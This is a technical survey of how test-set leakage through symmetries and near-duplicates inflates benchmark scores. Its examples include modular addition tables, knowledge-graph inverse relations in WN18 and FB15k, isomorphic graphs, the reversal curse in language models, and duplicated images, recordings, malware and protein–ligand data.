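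Tomàs and colleagues describe failures that are not caused by a shortage of data. Their kernel method, a Recursive Feature Machine, repeatedly adjusts its measure of similarity. In each round, it fits the training cells, finds the input features that most affect its predictions, and gives those features more weight in the next round. Trained on a random half of the addition table modulo 61, it reaches 100% test accuracy.

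The diagonal experiment reduced accuracy to 0%, even though more than 98% of the table was in the training set. The team then moved one randomly chosen cell from the training set to the test set. With a Gaussian similarity measure, accuracy jumped to 98%. With a quadratic measure, accuracy rose more slowly, reaching 62% after 100 cells were removed from the training set and 91% after 200.

So the learner did better with less data. The moved cell leaks under the swap, but it is only one of 62 test cells and can't be responsible for the jump. The move changed the symmetry of the training set. Before, swapping the two numbers in every training cell gave back the same training set, but afterwards one training cell's partner was in the test set.

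Three variations support this explanation. When the team moved cells out of training in swapped pairs, the training set stayed symmetric and accuracy stayed near zero, no matter how many pairs they moved. Moving some diagonal cells back into training didn't help either, because each is its own partner. When the team hid only two cells of the table, the learner failed if the same reflection left both cells in place, and succeeded otherwise.

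The learner's internal weights suggest why. After training without the diagonal, they matched the pattern for two transformations: doing nothing and swapping the numbers. A learner with only these two transformations can't reach a diagonal cell from any other cell.

Tomàs and colleagues then initialized a new learner with these weights and trained it on a random half of the table modulo 29. It got a held-out cell right if and only if the swapped cell was in the training set. This is the swapper from the earlier examples, but here it emerged from training. It would score about 50% on such a split, with no later improvement, even though it fits the training data perfectly.

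### Too little information, or a training set that is too symmetric?

Tian and colleagues attribute their network's failures to a lack of information, and Tomàs and colleagues attribute their learner's failures to symmetry. Both accounts fit the grouped split at 50%, which has low coverage and a perfectly symmetric training set. But a lack of information can't explain why Tomàs and colleagues' Gaussian learner, which has 98% of the table, improves when it loses a cell. Tian and colleagues' network is hard to explain by symmetry, because it still failed when 70% of pairs were kept together. That split separated about 1,400 pairs, and separating just one was enough to improve the Gaussian learner.

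The two teams used different learners and different test cells, so both could be right about their own case. To test which explanation holds for a given learner, an experimenter could gradually increase the training share while keeping every pair together, so that the training set stays symmetric. If Tian and colleagues' transformer fails because it lacks information, it should start to generalize once about 65% to 70% of the table is in training. If symmetry is the cause, it should still fail at 90%, then generalize when the experimenter removes one cell of one pair from training.

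*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* contains something close to this experiment for other networks. Alongside its random split at 33%, it has a split modulo 61 with a symmetric training set, which contains 55% of the table and no partner of any held-out cell. The random split also covers about 55% of the table if we count cells whose partner is in training, so the comparison is fair. Held-out accuracy rose in both splits, so a symmetric training set did not prevent generalization in these networks.

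Adding swapped copies instead of withholding them leads to a similar conclusion. Park, Kim and Kim, in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024), added the swapped version of training equations to the training set. This makes the set more symmetric without changing its coverage, so it should hurt performance if symmetry is the obstacle. For multiplication with 4,000 training examples, the network had been stuck at 60% accuracy, but it grokked with the copies added.

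The effect on speed was mixed. With 5,000 addition examples, the average time to grokking fell from about 27,000 steps to 10,000, though the runs varied enormously. With 4,000 examples, the average time doubled. Some of the runs that never grokked also scored higher with the copies, but this is weak evidence of learning, because an added copy contains the answer to a test cell unless the experimenter removes that cell from the test.

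For neural networks, the evidence favours a lack of information as the explanation, and the symmetry trap looks like a property of this type of kernel learner. Even this type of learner can avoid the trap. When Tomàs and colleagues hid the cells that one reflection leaves in place and started the learner with weights for a different reflection, it scored 100%, although the training set was as symmetric as before. They say that the training set's symmetry is not the full explanation.

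### Subtraction leaks too

Choosing an operation in which order matters does not always avoid the problem. In subtraction, 4−2 and 2−4 have different answers, but *b*−*a* is always the negative of *a*−*b*. Modulo 5, 4−2 is 2, so 2−4 must be −2, which is 3.

To use this relation, a network has to learn which symbol is the negative of which. A random half of the subtraction table modulo 97 contains both a − b and b − a for about a quarter of the pairs of numbers, which gives about 24 examples for each pair of opposite answers. A network could learn the negatives from these examples and then get about half of the test cells right without being able to subtract.

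Subtraction also has a symmetry that leaves the answer unchanged. Swapping the two numbers and negating both turns (3,1) into (4,2) modulo 5, and both differences are 2. Tomàs and colleagues list this as subtraction's reflection, and Hwang and Park use the same identity as subtraction's counterpart to commutativity. A grouped split that keeps only (*a*,*b*) and (*b*,*a*) together would miss this symmetry.

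The same is true of Lieberum's next task, combining rearrangements of five objects. Order matters there, but the result of doing *x* and then *y* determines the result of undoing *y* and then undoing *x*. Every table of this type, in which each element has an inverse, has such a relation. A non-commutative operation therefore replaces a leak that is easy to exploit with one that takes more learning to exploit.

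### Which symmetries count as leakage

Tomàs and colleagues show that the 2*p* symmetries built from swaps and shifts form the dihedral group, which also describes the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. Half are shifts, which take (*a*,*b*) to (*a*+*k*, *b*−*k*) and include the shift by zero, which does nothing. The other half are reflections, which take (*a*,*b*) to (*b*−*k*, *a*+*k*). The swap is the reflection with *k* = 0.

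Exactly one reflection maps a given cell to itself, and each of the others maps it to a different partner. In the table modulo 97, each test cell therefore has 96 relatives, and the chance that a random half-and-half split keeps all of them out of training is about 1 in 10²⁹. This makes clean accuracy impossible to measure under the full group. A grouped split doesn't solve the problem, because it would have to keep every cell with a given answer out of training, and a network can't learn to produce an answer it has never seen.

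One reasonable rule is to count a symmetry as a leak if it can be stated without knowing what the symbols mean. The swap qualifies, since "exchange the two symbols" works in any table. A shift does not, because it requires knowing which symbol comes after which, and that order is most of what there is to learn about addition. Negation falls in between, as it requires matching each symbol with its opposite but not ordering them all.

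This rule depends on the learner, which is a weakness. For a network with separate inputs for each position, like Salah and Yevick's, even the swap requires matching 97 inputs on one side with 97 on the other, so it is no easier than any other reflection. Kvinge and colleagues similarly note that transformers are better suited to learning commutativity because they represent a number the same way in either position, apart from the positional code. A language model trained on ordinary text has already learned the order of the numbers, so shifts are as available to it as the swap, and a held-out cell of an addition table tests very little.

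In the kernel experiments, Tomàs and colleagues also gave the learner the weights for the reflection with *k* = 10 instead of the swap. It again got a predictable set of held-out cells right, but this time they were the cells whose partner under that reflection was in training. The same split can therefore leak different cells to different learners, so experimenters who report a leak share should also state which symmetry it is based on.

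### Whether learning the symmetry is the point

Hwang and Park argue that generalization on such tasks consists of learning the task's symmetries, and that a network arranges its internal codes into a neat geometric pattern only afterwards. If they are right, a network that answers 4+2 from 2+4 has learned something true about addition, and this first becomes visible in the leaked cells. The leakage would then not seem to be a problem.

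The observed link between low symmetry violation and perfect test accuracy is less informative than it looks. If a network gets every cell right, its answers can't violate a symmetry of the task, so some link is inevitable. Kvinge and colleagues point out that even a complete lookup table would give the same answer for both orders of every swapped pair.

The interventions are more convincing. Hwang and Park added a penalty for violating the symmetries, and networks then generalized sooner across several tasks. With 80% of the addition table in training and no weight decay, the speed-up reached a hundredfold. Tan and Huang also sped up training with a penalty for disagreement between *a*+*b* and *b*+*a*. These results show that the symmetries are useful to a network, but not that a network trained without the penalty learns the rule by first learning the symmetries, because the penalty supplies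 information that such a network would have to learn from the data.

Hwang and Park count associativity as well as commutativity among the symmetries of addition, and associativity is a much stronger property. It means that (2+1)+4 equals 2+(1+4), which links the answers of different cells in a chain. A network that could apply it everywhere, and had learned the result of adding 1 to each number, could work out the whole table. Acquiring both properties may well amount to learning addition, whereas commutativity alone gives a network no way to answer a clean cell.

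Networks may also learn something narrower than the general rule that order doesn't matter. Kvinge and colleagues removed every equation containing one chosen number from training, then tested the network on sums with that number in both orders. A network that had learned the general rule would give the same answer for both orders, even if that answer was wrong. The transformers gave matching answers more often than chance would predict, but the rate of matches dropped early and never recovered, while for numbers seen in training it rose to nearly 100%.

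## Inverse relations and isomorphic graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Tokyo, capital of, Japan). These graphs usually lack many true facts, and knowledge-graph completion is the task of finding them. In the standard test, the evaluator hides one entity of a held-out triple and the model ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate. The evaluator then repeats this with the other entity hidden. Hits@1 is the share of these queries in which the correct entity ranks first, and Hits@10 is the share in which it ranks in the top ten. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the correct entity's rank, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25.

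For years, researchers compared their models mainly on two datasets, WN18 and FB15k. WN18 has 151,442 triples from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. FB15k has 592,213 triples from Freebase, a database of general facts. Both datasets contain most of their facts twice.

### The same fact in both directions

WordNet links "cat" and "feline" with the triples (cat, hypernym, feline) and (feline, hyponym, cat). A hypernym is a broader term, and a hyponym is a narrower one. If the first triple is in the training set and the second is in the test set, a program can answer the test query by swapping the entities and inverting the relation. Each such pair is an orbit of size two, like 2+4 and 4+2.

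Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) report in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that 94% of triples in WN18 and 81% in FB15k are affected, and they credit Toutanova and Chen (2015) with the discovery. In *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Akrami, Saeef and colleagues (2020) counted the test triples whose reverse is in the training set. They found 93.2% for WN18, close to the earlier figure, but only 70.3% for FB15k.

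The sizes of the splits help explain this difference, since test triples that have a reverse leak at a rate equal to the training share. WN18 has 93.4% of its triples in training, so its leak is about as large as it could be. FB15k has 81.6% in training, so a leak of 81% would require almost every triple to have a reverse. Akrami and colleagues' count, based on Freebase's own record of inverse relations, implies that about 86% do, so the 81% probably includes other links between the same two entities.

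### A lookup rule against neural networks

To measure the effect of this leak, Dettmers and colleagues built a program that uses only inverse relations. It first checks, for every pair of relations in the training set, how often a triple (*s*, *r*₁, *o*) occurs together with (*o*, *r*₂, *s*). If this happens often enough, the program treats *r*₁ and *r*₂ as inverses.

The threshold is 0.99 minus the share of the data outside the training set, because even perfect inverse relations have some partner triples outside that set. This gives about 0.92 for WN18 and 0.81 for FB15k. For each test triple, the program then looks for inverse matches outside the test set. If it finds *k* matches, it gives the correct answer a random rank from 1 to *k*. If it finds none, it gives a random rank among all the entities.

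The table compares this inverse model with the other models in their paper, including their own neural network, ConvE. All figures are percentages.

| Model | WN18 Hits@1 | WN18 Hits@10 | FB15k Hits@1 | FB15k Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DistMult** | 72.8 | 93.6 | 54.6 | 82.4 |
| **ComplEx** | 93.6 | 94.7 | 59.9 | 84.0 |
| **Gaifman** | 76.1 | 93.9 | 69.2 | 84.2 |
| **ANALOGY** | 93.9 | 94.7 | 64.6 | 85.4 |
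| **R-GCN** | 69.7 | 96.4 | 60.1 | 84.2 |
| **ConvE** | 93.5 | 95.6 | 55.8 | 83.1 |
| **Inverse model** | 95.3 | 96.4 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

On WN18, no model beat the inverse model on Hits@1 or Hits@10. On FB15k, it came second on Hits@1 but last by a wide margin on Hits@10, because it can't make a useful prediction when it finds no match. Its average rank on FB15k was 2,501, compared with 51 for ConvE.

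Most of the neural models are embedding models, which represent entities and relations as lists of numbers. Their scoring formulas make inverses easy to learn. For example, DistMult scores a triple by multiplying the three lists position by position and adding up the results, so swapping the head and the tail doesn't change the score. If training gives "hypernym" and "hyponym" the same numbers, (feline, hyponym, cat) gets the same score as (cat, hypernym, feline). TransE adds the relation's numbers to the head's and scores the triple by how close the result is to the tail's numbers, so it can represent an inverse by reversing the sign of each of the relation's numbers.

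### Duplicate and Cartesian-product relations

Akrami and colleagues found two more kinds of redundancy in FB15k. The first is duplicate relations, which they define as two relations that share more than 80% of their entity pairs. For example, one relation gives the position a footballer has played over a career, and another gives the player's position in a team. Most players never change position, so the two relations largely repeat each other. The second kind is pairs of relations that overlap in this way once the head and tail of one are swapped.

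The second is Cartesian-product relations, which hold between every member of one set and every member of another. FB15k has a "climate" relation linking cities to months, and since every city has a climate in every month, (Tokyo, climate, January) is trivially true. Freebase originally stored a temperature with each such pair, but FB15k omits the intermediate nodes that held these records together, so the temperatures are lost. Akrami and colleagues found that 142 of FB15k's 1,345 relations are of this type, though these relations account for only about 2% of the triples.

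The answer here can be inferred from the overall pattern of training triples, though not from any single one. A simple program can list all the heads and all the tails of a relation, check that most combinations occur, and predict the rest. By MRR, this program beat TransE on five of the nine relations tested, lost on three and tied on one. These relations are therefore easy to predict, but a simple rule does not always predict them better than a trained model.

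A check designed for inverses can also miss duplicates. Dettmers and colleagues recommended a third dataset, YAGO3-10, partly because their inverse model scored an MRR of only 0.01 on it. Akrami and colleagues then found that 2,561 of its 5,000 test triples have a duplicate in training, mainly because "plays for" and "is affiliated to" link the same athletes to the same clubs. A rule that also covered duplicates reached 51.6% Hits@1, higher than any embedding model they tested.

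### How far scores and rankings changed

FB15k-237 and WN18RR are versions of FB15k and WN18 with the inverse relations removed. When Akrami and colleagues retrained existing models on them, every score fell sharply. ConvE's MRR dropped from 0.945 on WN18 to 0.429 on WN18RR, and from 0.698 on FB15k to 0.305 on FB15k-237. The table gives Hits@10 for the two Freebase datasets. AMIE searches the graph for logical rules, and the other methods are embedding models.

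| Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| **TuckER** | 89.1 | 53.9 |
| **RotatE** | 88.1 | 53.2 |
| **AMIE** | 88.1 | 47.7 |
| **ConvE** | 85.6 | 48.1 |
| **ComplEx** | 72.7 | 42.3 |
| **DistMult** | 71.4 | 41.8 |
| **TransE** | 62.4 | 47.5 |

The best two models remained the best, but much of the apparent progress since TransE disappeared. TuckER's lead over TransE shrank from 27 points to 6, and ComplEx went from 10 points ahead to 5 points behind.

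Akrami and colleagues suspected that the newer models had improved mostly on redundant triples. Of the FB15k test triples on which these models beat TransE by Hits@1, 91% to 95% had a reverse or duplicate in training. Between 70% and 78% of all test triples did, which supports their suspicion. By MRR, the figure for ConvE is 78%, which is weak evidence because it is hardly above the share for all test triples.

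The drop in scores overstates the effect of the leak, because FB15k-237 is also smaller and harder than FB15k, with 272,115 training triples instead of 483,142. On FB15k, ConvE had an MRR of 0.734 on relations with redundancy and 0.454 on relations without it. The second score is well below its overall FB15k score of 0.698, but well above the 0.305 it achieved on FB15k-237.

### What the successors removed, and what they kept

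To make FB15k-237, Toutanova and Chen took the 401 most frequent relations in FB15k and kept one from each redundant group, which left 237. They also deleted every test triple whose two entities were directly linked in the training set. This removes more than leaks. For example, if the training set contains a person's place of birth, the test set can't include their place of death when it is the same city. These are different facts, though knowing one helps somewhat in guessing the other. The procedure left the Cartesian-product relations in place. All five embedding models that Akrami and colleagues checked had a perfect MRR on one of these, the relation between Olympic Games and types of medal.

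WN18RR has a more serious problem because some of its relations are their own inverse. Dettmers and colleagues kept one relation from each inverse pair, but a symmetric relation has no second relation to delete. For example, WordNet's "derivationally related form" links "question" to "inquire" and "inquire" to "question". Akrami and colleagues found that 1,052 of the 3,134 test triples (34%) still have their reverse in training. Dettmers and colleagues had already attributed their inverse model's MRR of 0.35 on WN18RR, against 0.01 on FB15k-237, to these symmetric relations.

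The remaining leak accounts for a large part of current scores. TuckER had the best Hits@1 on WN18RR in the re-evaluation, at 42.8%. If it got every leaked triple right, its accuracy on the other triples would be only about 14%. Models do very well on the symmetric relations, so its actual accuracy on the other triples is probably not much higher.

Both datasets are still in common use. *KG20C & KG20C-QA* (2025) calls them standard testbeds, and *OMNIA* (2026) uses them to evaluate a method based on language models. *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Completion with GNN Distillation and Probabilistic Interaction Modeling* (2025) credits both with "eliminating inverse relation leakage", which is wrong for a third of WN18RR's test set. *Graph Collaborative Attention Network for Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) still uses even the original FB15k, though it mentions the leak when describing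 FB15k-237.

### Whole graphs that are copies of each other

In graph classification, each item is an entire graph with one label. The graph might be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, and the label might be whether the molecule is toxic. A file lists the nodes in some order, but the order has no meaning. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the nodes of one can make its edges identical to the other's. Formally, there must be a one-to-one mapping *φ* between their nodes such that (*u*, *v*) is an edge in the first graph exactly when (*φ*(*u*), *φ*(*v*)) is an edge in the second.

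Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev (2019), in *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets*, searched 54 widely used datasets for isomorphic graphs and found them in 44. In 41 of these, more than a tenth of the graphs had at least one isomorphic copy. In MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, 42% of the graphs had one.

The search compared only the pattern of connections, so many of these copies are not really the same item. For example, two molecules can have the same shape but contain different atoms. When Ivanov and colleagues also required the node labels to match, the share in MUTAG fell to 19%. In the twelve Tox21 datasets of toxicity tests, it fell from about two thirds to about a tenth. In the SYNTHETIC dataset, an extreme case, all 300 graphs have the same structure and differ only in numbers attached to the nodes.

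Structural copies can therefore have different labels. In IMDB-MULTI, each graph shows which actors have worked together, and the label is a film genre. Small groups of actors often form the same pattern whatever the genre, and 75% of the graphs have the same structure as a graph with a different label. A copy in the training set is then little help in predicting a test graph's label, and may be misleading.

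Ivanov and colleagues report a neural network's accuracy on the whole test set and on the test graphs with a copy in training. Applying the clean-accuracy formula to these figures gives a rough estimate of the network's accuracy on new graphs. The estimate assumes that nearly every test graph with a copy in the dataset has one in training, which is reasonable because their tenfold cross-validation tests on only a tenth of the data at a time.

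| Dataset | Graphs with a copy | Whole test set | Copies | New graphs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COX2** | 61% | 82.0% | 87.2% | 75% |
| **PROTEINS** | 14% | 73.7% | 83.4% | 72% |
| **MUTAG** | 42% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 82% |
| **IMDB-BINARY** | 58% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 74% |
| **IMDB-MULTI** | 81% | 50.1% | 48.8% | 55% |

Only COX2 shows a large inflation. In IMDB-MULTI, the copies seem to lower the score, so testing on new graphs alone would give the network a higher score. The new graphs may also differ in difficulty, since a graph with an unusual structure is less likely to have a copy.

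The paper's estimate that isomorphism can inflate accuracy by up to five points is probably too high. It comes from a modified model that copies the training label when all graphs with the same structure, including the test graph, share one label. A real program would not have the test graph's label. When the modified model copied labels for every isomorphic test graph, the neural network gained almost three points on MUTAG, gained nothing on IMDB-BINARY and lost 2.5 points on COX2.

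### The reversal curse

The inverse model answers questions about reversed facts by looking them up. Language models often can't answer such questions, even when they can recall the fact in the order they were trained on. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For facts in this form, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts trained with the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description.

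"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training data stated these facts in each direction. GPT-4 could reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the difficulty lies in retrieving facts from the model's weights.

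The usual explanation is that these models learn by predicting the next word. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but answering the reversed question requires A to become more likely after B.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this effect from a failure to understand inverse relations. They trained small language models on invented family trees. Some facts appeared in one direction only, such as "A is the father of B". With suitable training, the models answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time, so they had learned that "father" and "son" are inverses. That question still goes from A to B, as the training sentence does. Accuracy was far lower when the question gave B and asked for A. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same gap, although they have no inverse relation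 to learn.

This matters for counting leaks because in knowledge-graph tests, the model must predict each end of a triple in turn. For a language model trained on "A is the father of B", the test triple (B, son, A) may leak when the model must predict B, but not when it must predict A.

Models can fail to reverse a fact even after seeing many other facts in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on 39,800 of 40,000 sentences, which covered nearly every fact in both directions. The 200 test sentences were reversals of facts in the training set. Every test item was therefore leaked, and the inverse model would have answered them all correctly, but a model trained to predict the next word scored close to 0%.

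A model trained to fill in hidden words scored 100% when training sometimes hid the entity that the reversed question asks for, and 0% when it never did. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were also far apart, which suggests that it stores them separately instead of deriving one from the other.

Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order, also have less trouble with reversals. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a one-layer model. In this model, the word B at position *j* adds *α*ᵢⱼ × *Y*_AB to the score for A at position *i*. The attention weight *α*ᵢⱼ depends on word positions, but *Y*_AB does not. Learning to fill in "[blank] is B" with A increases *Y*_AB, which also helps with "B is [blank]".

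This shared storage seems to conflict with the separate codes that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, but the two teams studied different models. The theory assumes that a word's position affects only the model's attention, which is not true of BERT, one of the models Coda-Forno and colleagues tested. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures persist even in models that can process text in both directions.

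Reasoning before answering partly overcomes the problem. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then trained it to reason about them. On pure reversals, it learned to propose possible answers and check each one in the direction it knew. It scored well above chance but was still far less accurate than when the facts were in the prompt, because it often made mistakes in checking.

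They compared this with adding training sentences that state what the facts imply. The added sentences gave better results on reversals at first, but the advantage disappeared on a separate set of facts for which the team had added none. Chaudhry and colleagues think the added sentences had probably included the test questions.

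## Near-duplicates in collected images, recordings, code and molecules

The symmetries so far have mostly been exact, such as a fact and its inverse. Datasets collected from the web, sensors or laboratories also contain unintended near-duplicates. A web scraper collects the same photograph from several sites, cropped or recompressed. A video camera records almost the same frame many times a second, and one patient contributes a dozen scans. Programmers copy each other's code, and chemists test many molecules on the same protein. A random split spreads these related items across the training and test sets.

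### Where to draw the line

An exact symmetry puts every item in exactly one orbit, but near-identity does not divide a dataset into separate groups like this. For example, each frame of a video may be nearly identical to the next, although the first and last frames look nothing alike. Researchers have to choose a measure of similarity and a threshold, and the leak share depends on both.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten benchmarks that convert a program's bytes into image pixels. In one of them, MaleVis, 38.3% of the test images have a near-duplicate in the training set at the strictest threshold, and 50.6% do at the threshold they chose.

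A method for finding near-duplicates can work on one dataset and fail on another. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) tried a common image fingerprint on a set of chest X-rays without duplicates. It wrongly flagged 93% of the test images, because chest X-rays all look alike. Their own measure, the correlation between pixels, flagged none. On a set of brain scans, pixel correlation flagged 460 of 1,600 test images at a threshold of 0.98 and still flagged 432 at 0.995, which suggests that most of these are real copies.

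### Photographs from the web

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 tiny photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Both come from a larger collection gathered through image search engines. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, paired each test image with the most similar training image, and one person then inspected the closest pairs. They found training duplicates for 286 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and 891 in CIFAR-100. Their headline figures of 3.3% and 10% are slightly higher because they include duplicates within the test set. Counts vary between teams, and an earlier one had found 8% for CIFAR-10.

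The image classifier ResNet-110 got 26.1% of the CIFAR-100 test set wrong, but only 2.9% of the leaked images. Barz and Denzler replaced all the duplicates with new images from the same source and retested six networks. The average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The drop of "between 9% and 14%" in their abstract is relative to the original error. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, the error rose by 3.2 points. By the clean-accuracy formula, the leak accounts for about 2.3 of these points, so the replacement images were probably a little harder than the original images that remained.

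Current image models train on far larger collections. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION, a set of about 400 million captioned web images, for the test images of five benchmarks. They found between 1.8% and 10.7% of the test images, depending on the benchmark. The true shares may be much higher, because at the threshold they used, the search recognized only 16% of copies that they had rotated, cropped or recoloured.

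A model trained on LAION was tested on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark. It correctly classified 67.7% of the photographs with a near-identical copy detected in LAION, compared with 53.5% of the others. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because widely circulated photographs may also be more typical of their class and therefore easier to classify. The leaked photographs were so few that including them raised the overall score by only 0.6 points, to 54.2%.

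Copies can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet test images with an apparently identical image in ImageNet's own training set, and 778 of these had a different label there. ResNet-50, which scored 80.4% overall, got only 29% of the 778 right but all 11 of the others. Among near-identical images, it scored 96% when the labels agreed and 31% when they differed. The network seems to have memorized the training labels, which helped only when the test label was the same. Perhaps ImageNet's creators had already removed most copies within each class, leaving those that appear under two different classes.

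### Several recordings of one person

The UCR archive is the standard benchmark for classifying time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or electricity use. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced the archive's 128 datasets to their origins. In 41 of them, the test set is not independent of the training set. Of these, 17 have at least one test series identical to a training series. In the other 24, the two sets share a source, such as a person, a machine or a recording session. For another 65 datasets, there is too little information to tell, so 41 is a lower bound.

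Swelam and colleagues scored MiniRocket, a time-series classifier, separately on the test series that have an identical copy in the training set and on the rest. The table adds the score on the whole test set, calculated from those two figures, to show how removing the duplicated test series changes the score. PEMS-SF comes from UEA, a companion archive. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Leaked test series | Accuracy on leaked series | Accuracy on whole test set | Accuracy after removal |
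|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PEMS-SF** | 45.7 | 100 | 82.7 | 68.1 |
| **PowerCons** | 37.2 | 100 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| **Crop** | 16.4 | 99.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| **Worms** | 13.0 | 100 | 74.0 | 70.1 |
| **ElectricDevices** | 2.7 | 36.5 | 74.2 | 75.2 |

ElectricDevices improves because some of its identical series have conflicting labels. Most of its matches are days when a device was simply on or off, so two different households could easily produce the same series.

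Sharing a person between the training and test sets can cause leakage even when no data is duplicated. Two heartbeats from one patient have different signals, but both reflect that patient's heart and the placement of the electrodes. To prevent this leakage, an experimenter must put all the data from each person, or from each recording session, on the same side of the split. Whether to group by person or by session depends on the task.

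Two UCR datasets use the same muscle recordings of five people making six hand grasps. In the first, the task is to identify the grasp. A classifier meant for new people should be tested on people who aren't in the training set, but all five people are in both sets. In the second, the task is to identify the person, so everyone must be in the training set. The test data should instead come from a separate recording session, but each person had only one session, so no split of these recordings can provide that.

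The general rule is to group data by whatever will be new when the system is in use. GesturePebbleZ1 and GesturePebbleZ2 contain gestures by the same four smartwatch wearers. In Z1, the training and test sets contain the same people recorded on different occasions, while Z2 has two people in the training set and the other two in the test set. Swelam and colleagues count Z1 among the 24 datasets with shared sources because they assume the classifier should work for new wearers. For a watch that learns its owner's gestures during setup, Z1 would be the better test. The count of 24 therefore depends partly on judgments about intended use, unlike the count of 17 datasets with identical series.

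The audit takes its title from three datasets in which the task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced a pressure recording. (The original study examined whether such recordings could reveal bleeding.) The training set contains the first part of each recording and the test set a later part, so a classifier may recognize the recording conditions rather than the pig. The Yoga dataset, where the task is to identify which of two actors appears in a video frame, has a similar problem. Its training and test sets share no frames, but each training frame closely resembles a test frame. The median distance between these pairs is 2.09, compared with 23.8 for random pairs.

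### Copied code

Malware comes in families of programs built from the same code, so a benchmark for classifying malware by family almost inevitably contains near-duplicates. Collectors usually discard files with the same hash, which is a fingerprint of a file's exact bytes. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate have different hashes, but they produce the same image if the benchmark converts only their program code into images. No hash occurs twice in MalNet-Tiny, yet Larson and Leach found that 14.9% of its test images are pixel-for-pixel copies of training images.

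Standard classifiers were retrained on seven of the benchmarks after each group of near-duplicates was reduced to a single image. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five benchmarks and did not change significantly on the other two. Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy by itself. But enlarging a training set with more copies of its own images did not improve accuracy, so the loss comes from test images with a near-duplicate in the training set.

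The same programs can leak between training and test splits in one format but not in another. When Larson and Leach drew the programs in the MOTIF collection as images, 19.7% were near-duplicates, and removing them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. When they described the same programs by lists of measured features, only 2.2% were near-duplicates, and removing them did not lower accuracy. An audit should therefore compare items in the form the model receives.

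For language models, the relevant training data also include whatever the developer collected before an experiment began. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They report that data leakage affected 57% of the papers in one place and 65% in another. Their breakdown supports the higher figure. They judged leakage to be present throughout 15 papers, present in part of 5, and only likely in 27, where they had no direct evidence, as when the test data were public before the model's training cutoff.

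Evertz and colleagues also measured how leakage affects scores. They trained a code model, CodeT5+, to detect security flaws, using three datasets, and added increasing shares of the test set to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. (F1 combines the share of flagged functions that are flawed with the share of flawed functions that the model flags.) The score then rose almost linearly as they leaked more, roughly as expected if the model does much better on leaked items and no better on the others.

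That experiment leaked exact items with their labels, so near-duplicates would probably have a smaller effect. It also doesn't show that the 27 "likely" papers have inflated scores. When Evertz and colleagues gave seven language models the first half of commit messages and functions from PrimeVul, one of the three datasets, none reproduced a single second half. A model might still benefit from text it can't reproduce, but this result is a reason not to count the "likely" papers as "present".

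### Related proteins and molecules

Drug designers want to predict how strongly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. Many models train on PDBbind, a database of about 19,400 protein–ligand pairs (complexes), and are tested on CASF-2016, which has 285. None of the test complexes is in the training set, but *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* notes that all of the test proteins and a third of the test ligands also appear there in other complexes.

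Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, built a filtered training set called PDBbind CleanSplit. Their filter removes a training complex if it meets all three of these conditions for any test complex:

- The two proteins have similar shapes, with a TM score above 0.8 (1 means identical).
- *T* + (1 − *d*) is above 0.8, where *T* is the chemical similarity of the two ligands (again, 1 means identical) and *d* is the typical distance between their atoms, in ångströms, when the proteins are laid over each other.
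- The two affinities differ by no more than 1 pK unit.

The second condition means that *d* must be less than *T* + 0.2. Two identical ligands therefore count as related if they are less than 1.2 ångströms apart, while ligands with a similarity of 0.6 must be less than 0.8 ångströms apart. The filter also removes training complexes that have almost the same ligand as a test complex and a similar affinity, regardless of the protein.

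Before filtering, 49% of the test complexes had a close relative in training. Removing 711 training complexes, about 4%, separated the two sets. Graber and colleagues then removed another 1,451 complexes that closely resembled other training complexes.

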